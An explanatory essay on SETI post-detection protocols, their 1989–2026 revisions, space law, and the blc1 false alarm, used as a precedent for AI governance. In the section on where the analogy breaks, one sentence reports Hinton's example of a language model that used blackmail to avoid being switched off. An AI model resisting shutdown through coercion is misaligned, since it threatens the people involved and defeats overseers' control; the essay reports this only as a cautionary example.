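# SETI post-detection protocols and first-contact planning as precedents for governing AI

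## The search for alien intelligence and why its plans are compared with AI policy

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence, or SETI, is the branch of astronomy that looks for signs of technology built by beings elsewhere in the universe. Since 1989 its practitioners have kept written rules, called post-detection protocols, for how to check a possible detection, whom to tell, and when to hold off answering. The best known is the Declaration of Principles of the International Academy of Astronautics, which adopted its latest version in June 2026. Nobody has used the rules in full, because nobody has confirmed a detection. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence compare the arrival of very capable AI with the arrival of aliens, and a few have proposed borrowing the astronomers' procedures.

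A prominent version of the comparison appeared in the British newspaper The Independent on 1 May 2014. In the opinion article *Stephen Hawking*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) imagined a superior alien civilisation sending word that it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote that humanity would probably not reply "OK, call us when you get here" and leave the lights on, but that this was more or less how it was treating AI. Stephen Hawking wrote the article with two other physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a textbook on AI.

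They argue that the risks of advanced AI are being neglected. No physical law, they note, rules out arrangements of matter that compute better than a human brain. A machine that surpassed people might then repeatedly improve its own design, a possibility they credit to Irving Good in 1965, and the outcome could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Yet they found little serious research on the risks outside a few non-profit institutes. They mention aliens only to show how odd this neglect is, since people would presumably not respond this way to another superior intelligence if they had as long to prepare. Their argument does not require AI systems to think like aliens, and they neither mentioned SETI's protocols nor suggested copying them.

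The argument is weakest at the word "presumably", because Hawking and his co-authors offered no evidence about how people prepare for aliens. Their imagined message also has a known sender and a date, and real astronomers have neither. SETI's history is the nearest available test of their guess, but an imperfect one, because the astronomers have been planning for a message that may never come.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, has since made the same charge of neglect, but with the aliens already here instead of decades away. In an interview for The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023), he said it was as if aliens had already landed and people had not quite noticed because the aliens spoke such good English. In the conversation transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he complained that very little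 was being done about the existential threat and added that humanity has no experience of dealing with things smarter than itself.

### Listening and transmitting

The modern search began around 1960, when the astronomer Frank Drake pointed a radio telescope at a few nearby stars. Searchers now look for many kinds of technosignatures, meaning observable evidence of extraterrestrial technology. The International Academy of Astronautics gives examples in its *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), including narrowband radio signals, laser light, excess infrared radiation from very large-scale energy use, and physical artefacts. The declaration does not cover unidentified objects in the Earth's atmosphere or alien life that has no technology.

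Much of the search has been for narrowband radio signals, which concentrate their power in a very small range of frequencies. Wright (2021), in *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, explains why astronomers take these as a sign of engineering. Natural sources are often clouds of gas, in which some atoms are moving towards the telescope and others away from it. The Doppler effect shifts the frequency of each atom's emission by a fraction equal to the atom's speed divided by the speed of light (Δf/f = v/c). At 1,420 megahertz, where hydrogen emits, a spread in speed of one kilometre per second widens the signal by nearly five kilohertz, whereas a radio transmitter can keep its carrier wave within about one hertz. A line narrower than thermal motion would make it in any gas that could have emitted it must therefore come from technology. Wright makes a similar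 argument about very short flashes, since a natural source bright enough to see across interstellar distances has to be large and usually cannot brighten and fade faster than light can cross it.

The inference points only to technology, which could be human. Lyall (1997), in *SETI and International Space Law*, warned that new satellite systems would add to the human transmissions searchers have to eliminate. An unverified signal that might be a technosignature is called a candidate signal, and much of the work on a candidate consists of ruling out human sources.

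Distance would make any conversation with an alien civilization slow. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, and the nearest star beyond the Sun is a little over four light years away, so even there a question and its answer would take more than eight years. The message that Drake and the astronomer Carl Sagan composed for the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico is on its way to a target some 25,000 light years away, and any reply would take as long again (Bilder, 2020, *On the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence (SETI)*). A signal also would not prove that its senders still exist, since, as Wright points out, a transmitter might outlast its builders.

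All of this is so far hypothetical. Bilder wrote in 2020 that there was no evidence of any life beyond Earth, and the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) still described a confirmed detection as a future possibility in its press release announcing the new Declaration. Wright says theorists in the field work from "a position of extreme ignorance", with a sample of one inhabited planet.

The Arecibo message was an example of messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI), which means deliberately transmitting to possible civilisations before anyone has detected one. SETI only listens, which does not reveal our presence. Hawking warned in 2010 that a more advanced civilisation would probably destroy us, and in 2014 he warned about AI. Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, compared the two warnings and observed that, taken seriously, they could imply that people should neither search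 for such civilisations nor try to build superior machines. Yet in 2015 Hawking and the billionaire Yuri Milner launched Breakthrough Listen, a $100 million search programme. This was consistent with his 2010 warning because he feared contact, which listening alone does not bring about.

Critics of messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) want nobody to transmit, while defenders say a century of radio and television leakage has already revealed Earth's presence. The Declaration takes no position on this dispute, and a footnote excludes messages sent before a confirmed detection. *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (2012) reported that no other guidelines covered those messages either.

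### Who can bind whom

The Academy, which wrote the Declaration, is a non-governmental organisation founded in 1960 that draws its experts from space agencies, universities and industry. Its SETI Committee dates from 1971. The Academy has no power over anyone, and the Declaration is guidance for the people and institutions that search. Denning, Garrett and colleagues, who worked on the revision, describe the original 1989 version as a voluntary framework.

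Governments discuss space law in the United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS). The committee cannot bind anyone by itself, but a treaty it considers can become binding on the states that join it. According to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs page *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, the committee's legal subcommittee considered the Outer Space Treaty in 1966, the General Assembly reached agreement on it the same year, and it entered into force in October 1967.

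The UN Secretary-General's role is to receive information and pass it on. Discoverers following the Declaration would report a confirmed detection to the Secretary-General as well as to scientists and the public. Neither the Declaration nor the Outer Space Treaty gives the Secretary-General any power to decide what happens next.

Most of what governs SETI is therefore soft law at best, meaning written norms that parties should follow although no court or agency enforces them. Lyall, a professor of public law, used the term for the declarations of principle that the General Assembly adopts on the advice of COPUOS. These are weaker than treaties, but each state that assents affirms that it will try to observe them. If states then follow the principles in the belief that they must, the principles become customary international law. The SETI Declaration is weaker than these declarations because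 no states are parties to it. Bilder still expects professionally responsible researchers to comply in most cases, though he allows that strong pressure, such as from a government, might make some of them break the rules.

Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty is the closest that binding law comes to a duty to report. States that conduct activities in outer space agree to inform the Secretary-General, the public and the international scientific community of the "nature, conduct, locations and results" of those activities, "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". Lyall remarked that any competent lawyer could use the last phrase to justify almost any secrecy. The International Institute of Space Law's *An Expert Legal Analysis of Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty* (2026) concludes that the article is "not strictly a mandatory reporting regime". The treaty sets no format, deadline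 or penalty. States have made slightly more than sixty formal submissions that refer to Article XI, or about one a year in total since 1967, and tend to rely on press releases and websites instead. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) treats ordinary scientific publication as usually enough to meet the duty, and notes that nobody has tested in international law whether a state would be liable for concealing harmful activities.

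It is also doubtful whether Article XI covers a SETI detection. The Institute reads "activities in outer space" broadly, as operations in Earth orbit and beyond, but a radio telescope on the ground only receives signals and does nothing in space. A government that wanted to stay silent could argue that listening from its own territory falls outside the article. Little in the treaty's history would contradict that argument, since by Lyall's account the people who drafted the space treaties did not have SETI in mind. The only clear reference to extraterrestrial life he found was in the Moon Agreement of 1979, which requires states to tell the Secretary-General of any sign of organic life. Nine states had ratified it when he wrote.

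### Two readings of the precedent

People who look to SETI for guidance on AI can draw two quite different lessons from this record, and Bilder's article contains material for both.

On a hopeful reading, SETI offers usable procedures, written in advance, for meeting an unknown intelligence. SETI researchers drew up their own rules without waiting for governments. Under these rules, they have a finding checked independently before announcing it, then tell everyone, and send no reply until there has been international consultation. Bilder thinks these principles already deal well with the most important issues. If so, AI developers could adopt many of them, since a rule such as independent checking works the same way whatever is being examined.

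On a sceptical reading, SETI shows how little gets settled when the other intelligence a plan concerns is not known to exist. Bilder argues against a treaty largely on these grounds, saying that aliens are unproven, contact soon is unlikely, only a few countries do the research, and the UN has more urgent business. The result is visible in the 2026 Declaration, which leaves the procedures for consulting on a reply to "a separate agreement, declaration, or arrangement". Nobody has settled them in the thirty-seven years since the first version. On this reading, AI governance should go better because the systems exist and governments have something definite to argue about.

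But the plans may be thin for reasons unrelated to the lack of any known aliens. Lyall favoured putting the rules on detection into a treaty if the UN's crowded agenda allowed it. He was much less hopeful about a binding rule on replies, because he doubted that states would limit their freedom of action on such a matter. States would still be reluctant when a signal arrived, and might well be more so. If plans are thin because no aliens have been found, AI plans should become more detailed as the systems become more capable. But if they are thin because states and companies prefer to avoid commitments, AI plans could stay thin even with AI already in wide use. Plans for asteroid impacts offer one way to tell these explanations apart, because asteroids certainly exist and sometimes hit the Earth.

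Each reading could be right about a different part of the rules. The steps up to an announcement could be sound, even if the rules contain almost nothing about what to do afterward.

### Where the analogy could break

How much of either lesson carries over depends on how alike the two encounters are. No one on Earth causes an alien signal to arrive or can call it back, whereas people build AI systems and can choose to wait or stop. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Hinton's view that these new beings will soon be much smarter than us. In this respect, making AI is more like METI than SETI, because a small group chooses to bring about an encounter whose consequences could affect everybody. This makes the Declaration an awkward model for AI policy, since its footnote excludes METI before a detection.

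Speed is another difference. The Declaration's rule against replying before international consultation adds relatively little delay when the other party is far away. A question to a star forty light years away and its answer would take eighty years, so five years of talks at the UN would hardly matter. An AI system answers in seconds, and the public is already talking to it. In the 2025 interview, Hinton also worried that Ray Kurzweil, who has predicted superintelligence by 2029, might be right about the date. The Academy's committee took from 2022 to 2025 just to update its principles.

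AI developers can examine their system far more closely than astronomers could examine an alien sender. Astronomers can study only what reaches them, and they cannot question the sender without breaking the no-reply rule. Developers have the whole system, which they can copy exactly and run again under different conditions. A plan for AI can therefore call for tests before the public uses the system, an option SETI planners don't have. However, having access to a system does not mean that developers understand it. Hinton gave the example of a language model that resorted to blackmail to avoid being switched off, which nobody had trained it to do.

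The last difference is in who has authority over the people who encounter the other intelligence. SETI researchers are scattered across many countries. Some rely on private funding such as Milner's, others use state facilities such as China's FAST radio telescope, and the Academy has no authority over any of them. States could do more, because the Outer Space Treaty makes them responsible for the space activities of private bodies as well as their own, and they could attach conditions to the licences they grant. Governments can likewise tighten the national laws that AI companies operate under, although these companies have far more money at stake than any radio astronomer.

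Lyall at first thought it pointless to give the rules legal force, since no one would sue or imprison the discoverer of an alien civilisation for skipping a step. He changed his mind about the rules on detection because scientists at the margin might comply with a formal legal requirement but ignore "a private agreement among their colleagues".

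## The Declaration of Principles from 1989 to 2026

The private agreement that Lyall thought some scientists might ignore grew out of a 1985 proposal by Allan Goodman of Georgetown University. He suggested a four-step code of conduct for a detection, which included public reporting, international consultation and diplomatic immunity for any visiting aliens. *New SETI Protocols* (Cooper and Hanks, 2025) describes how the idea then moved to the International Academy of Astronautics. John Billingham of NASA, who chaired the Academy's SETI committee, called a special meeting about it at a congress in Brighton in 1987, and Michael Michaud, a former US diplomat, combined the suggestions into one text.

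The drafters were partly trying to prevent embarrassment. Searchers had already picked up radar and other human transmissions that resembled what they were looking for, and signals that never recurred. The Christian Science Monitor's *Averting 'E.T.' Fraud* (May 1989) welcomed the guidelines as a guard against fraud and serious error. The drafters also worried about secrecy. American and Soviet scientists had led the field, and the minutes of the International Academy of Astronautics' *IAA SETI PC meeting* (2012) connect the 1989 text with the Cold War, when neither side wanted information hidden. Without rules, each discoverer and their employer would have decided alone whether to answer a signal, which Michaud called "a recipe for confusion" in *Policy Issues on Communication with ETI* (1998).

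The Academy endorsed the text in April 1989. By 1998 Michaud listed five more endorsers: the International Institute of Space Law, the International Astronautical Federation, the International Astronomical Union, the Committee on Space Research and a commission of the radio scientists' union. In 1992 the Academy asked every organisation running a radio search to sign the text, and all but one of the significant ones in the United States did. The endorsers were all scientific or professional bodies, and Michaud complained that inaccurate press reports had led people to mistake the text for a UN document or an agreement between governments.

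In 2010 the Academy's SETI group replaced the Declaration with a shorter version. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Minutes of Meeting held Thursday 30 September, 2010* (2010) record that twelve people met in Prague and others voted by email. Some of the email voters had suggested minor amendments, but the meeting voted on the text as it stood and approved it unanimously, apart from one or two abstentions by email. Two years later the Academy had still not finished approving it, and the 2012 minutes mention a further vote in which silence would count as a yes. The 2026 text nonetheless names the Academy as the body that adopted the 2010 version. A draft from September 2025 had named only its SETI Committee.

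Committee members soon judged the 2010 version out of date. The committee asked some of them to start a new review at a congress in Adelaide. Their paper, *A Report on The IAA Permanent SETI Committee's Review* (2018), said the 2010 version had not kept pace with the science and ignored the move from print to social media. The group that wrote the present text began work in 2022.

### A detection under the 2026 text

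Suppose a team at the Green Bank radio telescope in the United States picks up a narrowband signal that no natural source should produce. Under the first of the Declaration's eight principles, the team should try to authenticate it, ideally through independent observations by several facilities and more than one organisation, using different instruments and methods. Cooper and Hanks explain that the team needs outside help because the signal could be local interference, which would not also appear at Jodrell Bank in England or Parkes in Australia. If the evidence is in stored data instead, such as an image of a possible Dyson sphere (energy collectors surrounding a star), other groups would have to repeat the analysis.

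The team need not tell anyone about the checks while they are under way. If reporters ask, its institution should answer promptly, accurately and honestly, and it may have to speak up to dispel rumours. Anything unconfirmed should be labelled as such. These provisions conflict when someone asks directly about a promising candidate, because an honest answer discloses it. Michael Garrett, the radio astronomer who chairs the SETI Committee and led the revision, concedes that such secrets are hard to keep even in a small group. In Cooper (2026), *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI*, he gives the example of the first gravitational-wave discovery, which leaked before publication.

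Earlier versions were stricter at this stage. In 1989 the parties agreed to announce nothing until they knew whether the evidence was credible, and the 2010 text ruled out "premature disclosures". The 2026 text contains no such ban, although Garrett still tells journalists that nobody should announce a signal before independent verification. It adds a rule that scientists should promptly make it known if a candidate turns out not to be extraterrestrial. This rule applies only to candidates that someone has already reported, so a team that privately checks a signal and dismisses it does not have to disclose it. Astronomy's *The real disclosure day* (2026) presents the rule more broadly, as a duty to disclose every candidate that fails.

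A detection counts as confirmed when the other investigators involved agree and the discoverers judge the certainty credible. There is no outside panel or numerical threshold. The discoverers or their institution should then promptly report the detection in full to the public, the scientific community and the UN Secretary-General, and should have the opportunity to make the first public announcement. The 1989 declaration cites Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty as the basis for notifying the Secretary-General. Later versions keep the notice without citing the treaty. They also drop a 1989 provision that discoverers should inform their national authorities, so the 2026 text gives scientists no duty to tell their own governments before they tell the public.

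The discoverers should also write a formal verification report containing the underlying data, their analysis and conclusions, and any information they found in the signal. They should submit it for peer review and send copies to a list of scientific, legal and UN bodies. It is unclear whether peer review comes before or after the announcement. Cooper and Hanks put it before, but waiting for referees is hard to reconcile with the instruction to report promptly. Publishing a signal's content may also be hard if states or companies want it for themselves. In October, *Beyond The Beacon* (Cowing, 2026) announced a paper by Garrett on this problem.

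The data should go into at least two repositories in different parts of the world, along with the methods and code other scientists need to repeat the analysis. Cooper and Hanks point out that if the signal never came back and the data were lost, people could call the discovery a hoax. If the evidence is a radio signal, the discoverers should also seek international agreement through the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates use of the radio spectrum, to keep the signal's frequency clear. Under the 1989 text, which was more practical here, discoverers were to immediately notify the Union's head, who could use its weekly circular to ask for fewer transmissions on that frequency.

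The discoverers could turn to the Post-Detection Sub-Committee for non-binding guidance and interpretation on what comes next. Its members should come from science, ethics, law, social science and communications. The SETI Committee had not yet set up the sub-committee when the International Academy of Astronautics announced the new Declaration in June 2026.

The 1989 drafters already wanted an international committee to form once credible evidence appeared, with a current list of willing members so that it could assemble quickly. By 2010 there was a standing group, and its chair, Davies, wanted it to spend less time on managing "the Big Day" and more on the long-term effects on society. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) refers to reconstituting that group, so it had evidently lapsed. Staffing a new one may be slow. The SETI Committee could not appoint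 any new members because the Academy was late in issuing new terms of reference (Garrett, 2024, *Chair's Notes*; Garrett, 2025, *IAA SETI Committee*). The advisory group is missing because of the Academy's administrative delays, not because no alien has been found. At the 2025 meeting the anthropologist Kathryn Denning, one of the four drafters, said the committee needed more expertise from other disciplines.

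Other people have started working on the same questions independently of the Academy. The SETI Post-Detection Hub at the University of St Andrews in Scotland began in late 2022 and had about fifty people by August 2025. They come from many disciplines and countries and study how a discovery would affect society and who should govern the response. Some of them also sit on the SETI Committee.

Garrett said the spread of outside discussion was one reason for the revision. Without naming the Hub, he told Cooper and Hanks that many groups discussing the subject do no SETI research, and that his committee did not want other people telling it how to work. But he also thinks astronomers should not decide what happens after a discovery. These views are compatible if the committee's authority ends at the announcement, and most of the Declaration's detail covers the period up to that point.

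### What each version added and dropped

The table compares the three versions. The 1989 column follows the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989), and the 2010 column follows the copy in the SETI Institute's *Protocols for an ETI Signal Detection*.

| | 1989 | 2010 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
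| Principles | Nine | Eight | Eight |
| Who commits | Parties, on a list the Academy circulates every year | Signatories, on a list the Academy keeps | No signatories |
| Scope | A signal or other evidence | A signal or other evidence, with radio mainly in mind | All technosignatures, but nothing in the Earth's atmosphere |
| Public statements before confirmation | None until the parties judge the evidence | No premature disclosures | Permissible with a label |
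| Failed candidates | Discoverer may publish them as an unknown phenomenon | No rule | Prompt correction if someone has already reported them |
| Who hears of a confirmed detection | Other parties, astronomers worldwide, the Secretary-General, seven listed bodies, the public | The public, scientists, the Secretary-General, the International Astronomical Union | The public, scientists, the Secretary-General, a longer list of bodies |
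| Storage of data | Permanent | Permanent | At least two repositories in different places |
| Explaining a candidate to the public | No rule | Rio Scale or equivalent | Best practice in science communication |
| Safety of researchers | No rule | No rule | Institutions should protect staff and their careers |
| Advice after a detection | Committee forms once there is credible evidence | Standing task group | Standing sub-committee |
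| Condition for a reply | Consultations "have taken place" | Signatories first seek "guidance and consent" | Consultations have an outcome |
| How to consult | Separate agreement | No provision | Separate agreement |
| METI | No mention | No mention | Excluded in a footnote |

The 2026 declaration restores some parts of the 1989 version that the 2010 version dropped. Astronomy lists the Committee on Space Research and the International Institute of Space Law as additions to the list of bodies to notify. They are new compared with 2010, but both were on the 1989 list. The separate agreement on consultation was also dropped in 2010 and restored in 2026.

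The wider scope is a real change, since Garrett and colleagues say the 2010 text was written mainly with radio in mind. Committee members disagreed over whether to also include unidentified objects in the sky. Most were against it, though the astronomer Avi Loeb was among those in favour. Garrett settled the disagreement by setting a lower limit of 100 kilometres above the ground, which would include an alien probe passing through the solar system but exclude a strange light over a city.

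The provisions on researchers' safety are also new. Institutions should protect their staff from danger and from damage to their careers, and individual scientists may refuse to deal with the media as long as they do their best to ensure that their institution keeps the public informed. The Academy was concerned about harassment and the publication of private addresses. Garrett thinks the discoverer will probably be an astronomer looking for something else, who has never read the Declaration and may post the finding online before anyone has checked it. He hopes the passages on safety will warn such a person about what they might face.

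The drafters dropped the Rio Scale, a system for rating how important a claimed detection is. They replaced it with "best practices" in science communication and in risk communication, which means telling people about an uncertain danger without misleading or alarming them. Each institution can therefore choose its own standard, rather than use a common scale, until the Academy publishes the guidelines it has promised.

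Denning has a related worry about what people say before there is anything to announce. *What Happens After First Contact?* (Blue Marble Space and Lau, 2026) summarises a talk she gave in March 2026. Denning, who trained as an archaeologist, explained that archaeologists learn to resist telling unconstrained stories about people they cannot interview. SETI researchers face the same temptation because they have almost no data. She warned that the speculation does harm, because when a real discovery comes, people will interpret it through the stories they already know.

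Her warning is a fair reason to keep some of the plans short on detail, because detailed instructions for dealing with a particular kind of alien would mostly be guesses. It is a much weaker reason to leave out things that depend on humans, such as who may call a meeting and how its participants reach a decision.

### The no-reply rule

Under the seventh principle of the 2026 text, SETI practitioners should cooperate with international consultations on whether to respond and what to say, and "pending the outcome of such consultations, no reply should be sent". The consultations should go through the United Nations and other broadly representative international bodies.

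The condition for replying has changed twice since 1989, although the basic idea is the same. The Academy's press release presented the 2026 rule as reaffirming a principle from 1989, and Astronomy reported that the rule had not changed since 2010. The 1989 text required only that consultations take place, so someone could have consulted, heard nothing but objections and transmitted anyway. In 2010 signatories promised not to respond without first seeking the "guidance and consent" of a body such as the UN. That reads as a requirement for permission, although strictly they promised only to seek it. The 2026 text does not include the word "consent". Under it, nobody should reply until the consultations have an outcome, but it does not state that anyone must obey that outcome.

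Garrett and colleagues report that the October 2024 draft worded this clause more strongly than the 2010 version. On 1 August 2025 they offered a less stringent alternative for discussion and said they expected further debate. In June 2026 the Academy adopted the clause unchanged from the draft of 25 September 2025. In their paper, Garrett and colleagues reproduce only the September wording and do not explain who objected to the stronger version or why.

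Read literally, the final wording favours silence. If nobody starts the consultations, the time for a reply never comes. This would suit anyone who fears contact, but the UN could also prevent a reply for ever by failing to discuss the matter. The delay would matter little over interstellar distances, though Michaud expected politicians to feel pressure to react quickly. Garrett is "pretty sure" that his committee would advise against replying.

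The 1989 no-reply rule applied to a response to any "signal or other evidence", but since 2010 the rule has applied only after a confirmed detection. It therefore does not cover someone who transmits to the source of a promising but unconfirmed signal. The footnote on METI does not cover the period before confirmation either. A hasty reply is perhaps most likely during that period, since rumours may be spreading while the checks are unfinished.

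Excluding METI makes the declaration narrower than the position Michaud described in 1998, when most people in the debate thought that deliberate broadcasts should also wait for some form of international consultation. The declaration says little about METI because its drafters disagreed. Garrett calls the subject "a bit of a hot potato". He told Cooper and Hanks that people fell out during the last attempt to write rules for it, that the argument became personal, and that he did not want that on his committee.

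The largest omission is still the procedure for international consultations on replying to a signal. The 1989 declaration states that it "will be the subject of a separate agreement, declaration or arrangement", and the 2026 declaration repeats this in nearly the same words. The International Academy of Astronautics' 1995 *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* would have placed the consultations in COPUOS, but it remained a draft.

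Some details of a procedure might reasonably wait for a signal, because a message addressed to Earth would raise different questions from waste heat around a distant star, and a probe in the solar system would leave less time. But people could decide who convenes the talks and which states and experts take part without knowing anything about the sender. The lack of a known alien may explain why nobody has hurried to do so.

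### Who took part in the revision

According to the Academy's press release, the 2026 update "involved more than 350 SETI researchers and practitioners". According to Garrett and colleagues, that is how many people the drafters invited to comment in August 2025. Thirty of them filled in the main form.

The first of two consultation rounds began in April 2025, when the four drafters (Garrett, Denning, the space lawyer Leslie Tennen and the science communication specialist Carol Oliver) sent a draft to the SETI Committee. Members could use an online form to score each principle from 1 to 10 and comment anonymously. About 15 per cent of members responded within the three weeks allowed, or around fourteen people, given Cooper and Hanks's figure of more than ninety members. The drafters used ChatGPT to help sort the comments by principle, then wrote a new version.

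In August they invited many more people to respond. Besides the committee, they wrote to a mailing list that reached about 215 other SETI researchers, a network of about 120 early-career scientists called the Order of the Octopus, the St Andrews Hub and some twenty-five experts in space law. Many people were on more than one list. The thirty responses amount to less than 9 per cent of those invited. Twenty-seven people rated the draft as a whole, and the published satisfaction figure is that over 70 per cent of them, or about twenty people, gave it 8 or more out of 10.

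A low response is not a sign of opposition, since people who were content with the draft or away in August had little reason to fill in a form. Those who did respond came from several continents and a range of professions and ages. Members could also speak at the committee's annual meetings, which each drew about forty-five people in person and online. A suggestion at the 2025 meeting to include a contact address for enquiries led to a contact form in the final text. Still, calling members "involved" because they received an email overstates their participation.

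The committee's vote is better evidence of support. It ran from December 2025 to January 2026 and was planned as an anonymous electronic ballot, decided by a simple majority of votes cast. *A new version of the SETI protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2026) reports a very high approval rate but gives neither the turnout nor the count. Those numbers matter more than they would for a treaty, because the declaration has no signatories and its only authority comes from the agreement of the people it is meant for.

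### Best practice without signatures

Garrett acknowledges that the Declaration binds nobody. "We can't enforce anything," he told Cooper and Hanks. The committee's 2012 minutes record that "there is not much utility" in the protocols and that they serve to define and promote an ethical approach.

The drafters say they were recording good professional practice, which does not need a penalty behind it. At the 2024 meeting in Milan, members generally felt that asking people or institutions to sign might be neither appropriate nor realistic, and some suggested that the text should not be too prescriptive. The drafters then decided that the protocols were the collective responsibility of everyone in the field and that nobody would sign. The 2026 text also mostly uses "should" for discoverers' duties, as the 1989 text did, which is softer than the 2010 text's "will" for verifying a signal and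 "shall" for reporting it.

Giving up signatures makes sense if the discoverer is likely to be an astronomer from outside SETI, because a pact among SETI organisations would not reach the person who most needs advice. The 1989 rules relied heavily on the parties telling one another first, which would have meant little to someone who had never heard of the rules.

But signatures were useful even without legal force. The SETI League (2010), a membership organisation for amateur and professional searchers, announced that it had become the first signatory of the 2010 text two days after the vote in Prague, while acknowledging that the provisions were not binding. If the League had later broken them, anyone could still have pointed to its public promise. Nobody has made a comparable promise about the 2026 text.

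The Declaration's lack of force matters more for some rules than for others. Verification is in the discoverer's own interest, since a scientist who announces aliens and then has to retract will look foolish, and colleagues will probably want to check the claim even without the Declaration. The incentives to follow the no-reply rule are much weaker. Someone who wants to reply may not be a scientist, and the rules on openness would help them, because anyone could use the published data to aim a transmitter. According to Cooper and Hanks, some people in SETI have suggested keeping the coordinates secret for this reason, which would break the commitment to full disclosure. In 1998 Michaud took comfort from how few people had access to a powerful enough transmitter, but more people could gain access without any change to the Declaration.

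The drafters also defend the text by saying that they can revise it. *The Future of the SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Tennen, Denning and colleagues, 2024) proposed combining "timeless" principles with codes of conduct and best-practice documents that the committee could update regularly. This division is sensible because advice about social media will date faster than advice to check a signal twice. So far, though, revision has been slow. Twenty-one years passed between the first version and the second, and nearly sixteen between the second and the third, although committee members had called the second inadequate by 2018. In October 2025 the drafters still considered the codes of conduct, the best-practice documents and the procedures for consulting on a reply to be future work.

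## False alarms and the blc1 signal

Astronomers have had real occasion to practise only one part of the Declaration, which is checking a signal before claiming anything. Their most demanding case was blc1, a radio signal that appeared to come from Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. A team at Breakthrough Listen, the search programme that Hawking and Milner launched in 2015, found it in October 2020, and news of it reached The Guardian in less than two months. A year after the discovery, the team published its conclusion that the signal was human interference.

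### From four million signals to one

The 64-metre Parkes radio telescope in Australia, also known as Murriyang, collected the data from 29 April to 4 May 2019 while observing Proxima Centauri for flares. Breakthrough Listen recorded the same observations for its own search. According to Scientific American's *Alien Hunters Discover Mysterious Signal from Proxima Centauri*, Shane Smith, an undergraduate intern, began that search in June 2020 and found the signal in late October.

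*A radio technosignature search towards Proxima Centauri resulting in a signal-of-interest* (Smith, Price and colleagues, 2021) reports a search covering 26 hours and 9 minutes of observing, at frequencies from 0.7 to 4.0 gigahertz, in channels about four hertz wide. The software looked for narrowband signals, including ones whose frequency drifts. A transmitter on another planet accelerates relative to the telescope as both planets spin and orbit, so its signal drifts at a rate of νa/c, where ν is the frequency, a is the acceleration along the line of sight and c is the speed of light. The signal from a transmitter fixed to the ground near the telescope should not drift unless the transmitter's electronics do.

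The software found 4,172,702 "hits", narrow signals at least ten times stronger than the noise. Three-quarters of them did not drift, and 57 per cent lay in bands with registered transmitters. The next filter relied on the telescope alternating between the star and a reference source elsewhere in the sky. A signal from the star should vanish when the telescope turns away, while local interference usually stays. Only 5,160 hits appeared in successive observations of the star and in none of the reference observations between them.

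The researchers then inspected plots by eye, first of six consecutive pointings and then of twelve. They discarded any signal that appeared faintly in a reference observation or resembled one that did. They also checked which frequencies belonged to known transmitters. One event survived both rounds of plots but lay in a band used by navigation satellites. Only one event passed every check, and the team named it blc1, for "Breakthrough Listen candidate 1".

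The blc1 signal was a tone at 982.002 megahertz, less than four hertz wide. *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1* (Sheikh, Smith and colleagues, 2021) times it from 13:17 to 18:19 UTC on 29 April 2019, about five hours, though it was missing from some of the observations of the star in between. Smith and colleagues give about two and a half hours, presumably because they counted only the first four appearances. The frequency rose by about 0.03 hertz every second, which corresponds to an acceleration of one centimetre per second squared, and the rate changed smoothly, as it would for a transmitter on a turning planet. No one had registered a transmitter at that frequency within 1,000 kilometres.

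There were already reasons to doubt that blc1 was a transmission from Proxima Centauri. The tone was unmodulated, so it had no discernible content. Its frequency rose, but Sofia Sheikh, who led the analysis, told Scientific American that the team would have expected it to fall. The telescope's beam is also much wider than a star and contained some 22,000 known objects besides the target, so even a real signal from space could have been traced only to the direction of Proxima Centauri, not to the star itself.

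### How the team identified the interference

In *The blc1 signal is not alien*, Sheikh recalls that Smith's supervisor posted the plot to the group's Slack channel and that, unusually, nobody could explain it right away. The team went through the telescope's status reports, temperature records and chat logs, and checked whether the dish had been pointing towards the visitor centre.

The team then tried to match the drift to a moving source. A car or aircraft fast enough to produce it would have passed too quickly, and one slow enough to stay nearby for hours would have produced too little drift. The drift of signals from satellites in high orbits changed too rapidly, and no space probe matched. The team also examined an asteroid that had passed the Earth four days earlier and was within a degree of Proxima Centauri in the sky during the observation. A signal transmitted from the asteroid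 would have drifted in the opposite direction, and a reflection off it would have been too weak unless the asteroid had a very contrived shape.

The strongest evidence for blc1 was that it disappeared when the telescope turned away from the star, but this evidence was weaker than it looked. To catch flares, the observers spent thirty minutes at a time on the star and only five on each reference source, and most of the reference sources were quasars, which emit radio noise. Sheikh and colleagues calculate that these two effects would make the same signal about three times harder to detect in the reference observations. At its brightest, blc1 was 28 times stronger than the noise. A third of that is just over nine, below the software's threshold of ten, so the automatic filter could easily have missed blc1 if it was present in the reference observations. The team therefore checked all nine reference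 observations by hand. Eight showed nothing, and the ninth contained a faint signal that did not drift, which they judged inconclusive.

A group of similar signals settled the matter. The team found four fainter examples at the same frequency from other days of the campaign. A search of about 7,000 archived observations turned up a fifth, recorded four days before blc1 while the telescope was observing a different star. Three of the five definitely persisted when the telescope pointed away from its target, and the other two were unclear.

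The team also searched other frequencies at the time of blc1. They found 36 signals that drifted in frequency as blc1 did, and 27 more that mirrored its drift, falling where blc1 rose. All 63 also appeared in reference observations, so all were interference.

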